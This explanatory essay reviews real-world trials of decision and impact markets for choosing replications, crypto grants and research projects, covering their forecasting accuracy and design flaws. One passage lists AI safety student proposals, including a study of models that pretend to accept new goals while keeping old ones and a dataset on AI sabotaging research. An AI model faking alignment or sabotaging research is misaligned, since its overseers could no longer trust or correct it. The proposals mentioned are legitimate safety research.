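Felix Holzmeister and colleagues tested a market with this kind of lottery in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. The market was used to choose which published studies to repeat, rather than to award grants. The candidates were 41 social science experiments published in the journal *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018, all with participants recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The 162 traders all had PhDs or were studying for one, and each received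 100 tokens worth $50. They traded for two weeks in November 2021 on whether each finding would replicate.

The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the other 17. A winning share in a top or bottom study paid one token. Each of the other 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of being drawn, so a winning share in either of the two drawn paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens.

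| Group | Average price | Studies repeated | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 87% | 12 | 10 (83%) |
| 17 in the middle | 57% | 2 | 0 |
| 12 lowest prices | 30% | 12 | 4 (33%) |

The average prices in the top and bottom groups were very close to those groups' replication rates. Across all 26 studies, prices correlated with outcomes at 0.505, within the range of earlier replication markets. Traders still made useful forecasts when prices decided which studies to test. But the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.15 to 0.71, and the researchers called the evidence only "suggestive".

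The correlation also comes mostly from studies at the two ends of the price range, where good and bad studies are easiest to tell apart. This is the opposite of range restriction, so someone who repeated all 41 studies would probably find a weaker correlation. Holzmeister and colleagues had expected a correlation of about 0.67 even after allowing for the choice of studies with extreme prices.

A market may not have been necessary. Before trading, the same people estimated each study's chances in a survey, without being paid for accuracy. Their average estimates correlated at 0.476 with the outcomes and 0.90 with the eventual market prices. The market's Brier score was better than the survey's (0.188 versus 0.202), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Holzmeister and colleagues acknowledged that a simple poll might be a practical alternative.

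The experiment tested how well people forecast when prices determine which studies get repeated, but it did not show that the chosen studies were the most valuable ones to repeat. The researchers chose the studies with the highest and lowest prices to have the best chance of detecting a link between prices and outcomes. Someone looking for false findings would repeat only the studies with the lowest prices, and someone who wanted to learn as much as possible might choose those priced near 50%, most of which the experiment left out. None of these selection rules accounts for how important a finding is or how much it would cost to repeat.

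Forecasting a grant's result is also harder than forecasting whether a study will replicate, because a grant is supposed to change what happens, while repeating a study doesn't change whether its finding is true.

### Optimism's grants contest

In spring 2025, Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network, used a decision market to award grants. The market's forecasters and Optimism's Grants Council, which normally awards them, each chose five projects from the same list of 22. Winners received 100,000 of the network's OP tokens. Before the contest, Optimism said it wanted to know whether the forecasters' choices would grow more than the council's. It measured growth by "total value locked", the dollar value of the assets people had deposited in a project across a family of linked blockchains.

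The company Butter ran the markets with play money, but Optimism promised real rewards to the best forecasters. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters, nearly 90% of them new to its governance. The forecasters estimated how much each project would grow over 84 days if it received a grant. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* gives both rankings.

| Project | Forecasters' rank | Forecast growth | Council's rank |
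|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1 | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | 4 | $44 million | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | 5 | $41.2 million | Below 10 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | $39.7 million | 1 |
| Reservoir Protocol | 8 | $38.8 million | 5 |
| Gyroscope | 10 | $37.4 million | 4 |

The forecasters' five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's top five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. If both groups had chosen five projects at random, there would have been about an 18% chance of Balancer & Beets being on the forecasters' list but not the council's. The groups agreed on two projects, so the comparison depends on the three that each group chose separately. That is far too few to show which group chooses better when one project can account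 for most of the growth.

The forecasters chose the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer of all the projects either group chose. Both groups ranked Rocket Pool near the top, yet its measured growth was zero. Optimism thinks people confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself with the use of its token in other projects.

The forecasts were also much too high. Forecast growth for the five winners totaled about $239 million, nearly eight times the actual growth of about $31 million. Optimism suggests several reasons, including the markets' starting point, the lack of a real penalty for bad forecasts, and trading meant to help particular projects win. The markets' ranking could still be useful, as could the ranking by the scientists who overestimated the effects of experiments.

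### Whether the grants caused the growth

Optimism also tried to estimate how much the grants had contributed. The projects in fifth and sixth place had almost identical final prices, 0.41237 and 0.41201, but only the fifth received a grant from the contest. A regression discontinuity analysis compares projects like these, just above and just below the cutoff. If they are otherwise similar, a later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

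Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that funded projects appeared to grow more than others, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth. The analysis compared only 5 funded projects with 17 others, and most of its 8,514 observations were repeated daily measurements of the same projects.

This result suggests that forecasters may have picked projects that were already growing. That would be good forecasting, but it wouldn't show which projects needed the money, because Optimism didn't ask for forecasts of growth without a grant. The grants may still have had an effect, since such a small comparison could easily miss one.

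Members of the Grants Council objected to the whole comparison. In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, one member complained that the council had to act like traders, without knowing how projects planned to use the tokens. The member also said that most of the growth came from rising cryptocurrency prices. If the price of ether rises by 30%, a project with 1,000 ether on deposit grows by 30% in dollars even with no new deposits. Balancer & Beets had shrunk when measured in ether. The council had given the project a low score because it expected the grant to be used inefficiently.

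According to another council response, members were given little more than names on a spreadsheet and left some of their votes blank. The response suggested comparing the market with random selection instead. A representative of Optimism's foundation replied that the council had been free to follow its usual process and that the foundation had advised it to do so. Whoever was responsible, the council did not make its choices in the usual way, so the contest is weak evidence of how forecasters would compare with a normal grant panel.

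Butter's chief executive, Vaughn McKenzie-Landell, drew a much stronger conclusion in *InfoFi Domain*, writing that the market had produced $61.50 of growth per token, compared with $0.28 for the council, a 219-fold improvement. The ratio is so large mainly because the council's total growth was close to zero. By Butter's figures, the market's projects grew by about $31 million and the council's by $140,000. If one of the council's projects had grown by another $3 million, the ratio would have been about 10.

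### Trading with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, ran a follow-up in July 2025 using real money. Traders forecast how much money four lending services would attract on Uniswap's network, Unichain, over the next month, and the service with the highest forecast would receive $100,000 (Geer, 2025, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*). All four had published their plans for the grant, so traders had more information than Optimism's council said it had.

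Trading lasted five days, and *Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1* (2025) announced that a service called Morpho had won. According to the Uniswap Foundation's *Builder update 34*, 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 in total. Over the following 30 days, Morpho's deposits averaged $207 million, 11.8% above the forecast.

That is far better than Optimism's eightfold error, partly because the Uniswap forecast covered total deposits, much of which were already in place, instead of growth. McKenzie-Landell puts the growth at $77.8 million. If that is measured from the start of the contest, Morpho began with about $129 million, and the forecast of roughly $185 million implied growth of $56 million, 28% below the actual figure. This is still a big improvement, but it could be due to the clearer question, the shorter period or the use of real money.

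The result also can't show that the $100,000 caused the growth. *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) lists a separate $250,000 commitment for incentives to use Morpho on the same network. It also gives Morpho's deposits in September as $140 million, so some of the growth may not have lasted. The organisers cancelled bets on the other three services, so they could not test whether those forecasts were accurate.

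The Uniswap Foundation said trading by insiders had been a problem. Hanson wants people with inside information to trade because their trades make prices more accurate, but in a grant market the best-informed people often work for the applicants. Trading came to only $70,000 and the grant was worth $100,000, so an applicant could have had good reason to spend money raising its own price. Geer described plans for a second market to award two grants of $400,000 each, but no result appeared to be public by early December 2026.

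### Student research projects

Geodesic, a start-up working on AI safety, used a decision market to choose research projects for a student programme in Cambridge. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes nine proposals in three groups, each with its own mentors. The plan was to carry out the proposal with the best forecasts in each group. The proposals included a study of whether models that pretend to accept new goals keep their old ones, and a public dataset for studying how AI might sabotage research. Anyone could trade on the proposals with Manifold's play money.

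Traders bet on five outcomes for each proposal:

- the students write a post on the forum LessWrong that gets at least 50 upvotes;
- if so, the post gets at least 150;
- the students put a paper online within nine months;
- if so, a leading machine learning conference accepts it;
- if there is a paper, it gets at least ten citations within a year.

Geodesic planned to rank the proposals by averaging the five probabilities. This is a mistake, because three of them apply only if something else happens first. In the table, which uses invented figures, project X is more likely than project Y to achieve each of the five outcomes, but Y would rank higher.

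| Outcome | X: market price | Y: market price | X: overall chance | Y: overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post with 50 upvotes | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 150 upvotes, if the post gets 50 | 20% | 30% | 12% | 9% |
| Paper | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Conference, if there is a paper | 30% | 80% | 24% | 16% |
| Ten citations, if there is a paper | 40% | 90% | 32% | 18% |
| Average | 46% | 50% | 42% | 19% |

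Averaging the market prices rewards a project that will probably fail to produce a paper but would produce an excellent one if it succeeded. Geodesic could avoid this by multiplying each conditional probability by the chance that its condition is met. The average would still weight upvotes and citations equally, but it would account for how likely the project is to achieve each result.

A commenter asked whether Geodesic would choose some projects at random. Geodesic said it wouldn't, because the options were similar in kind, the market itself would decide, and the mentors were trading. Those are sensible precautions against Dynomight's problem, and the last two follow Hanson's advice, but they don't stop a trader from talking down one project to get another chosen, as in the example of the two developers. Mentors could also have favourites among the projects they would have to supervise.

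Another commenter objected that using upvotes as a measure would encourage people to chase them, a common problem with proxy outcomes. Geodesic replied that students had nothing extra to gain from upvotes, but conceded that traders might be tempted to influence a post's score.

The programme began in December 2025, so the deadlines for posts and papers have passed, but the markets on citation counts could stay open until September 2027. Even complete results would cover only the projects Geodesic chose.

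### Paying for results afterwards

An impact market gives forecasters a more direct role, because investors choose projects and pay for them with their own money. If a project succeeds, a funder later buys the credit for it from the investors. Investors therefore profit by predicting what the funder will value. Unlike a decision market, an impact market needs no cancelled bets, and every funded project is valued at the end.

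The blog Astral Codex Ten and Manifold tried such a market in 2023 with 18 projects, most of them related to forecasting. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, promised to spend between $20,000 and $40,000 on the results. After about six months, five judges valued each project, and the median of their valuations set its price.

Investors had put in $33,220, but the judges valued the results at $21,125. That total rose to $31,125 after Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifold decided to pay more for two projects they especially liked. At the judges' prices, 17 of the 18 projects lost money for their investors. The prices investors paid implied that all the projects together were worth about $45,000, more than Alexander had ever offered to spend. Some investors may have been happy to lose money for a good cause, but their valuations were too high as forecasts of what the judges would pay.

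The exception was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. One investor bought all of it for $300, less than 1% of the total invested, and the judges valued it at $7,500, more than a third of their original total. The lecturer had expected about 10 students and got 60. Alexander found the project hard to value because a rough calculation of its students' future charitable work could justify $100,000.

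Investors and judges disagreed about much more than this one project. Investors put the most money, $8,000, into subsidising markets on the exchange Polymarket, but the judges thought the subsidies added little to what already existed. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built around forecasts, but its founder went ahead and the judges valued it at $6,000. Investors may still have been right not to invest, because the founder wanted a valuation of $20,000 and they would have lost money at that price. An ordinary grant could have covered its costs.

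The judges were not an objective standard either. Chen was an investor, a judge and one of the final buyers. The judges also disagreed widely about Devansh Mehta's plan for an impact market in Indian investigative journalism. Four suggested fairly small amounts, but the fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, who became a judge because he was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, suggested $50,000. He thought the project would be worth either a great deal or nothing.

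The judges' median valuation of Mehta's project was $1,000. The average would have been at least $10,000, so the choice between median and average affected the result more than most of the judges' opinions did. Alexander felt that the judges had assessed the prospects of an unfinished project, which the impact market was supposed to avoid. He offered to let Mehta and his main investor turn down the $1,000 and sell their shares once the project was finished, for anywhere from nothing to $10,000.
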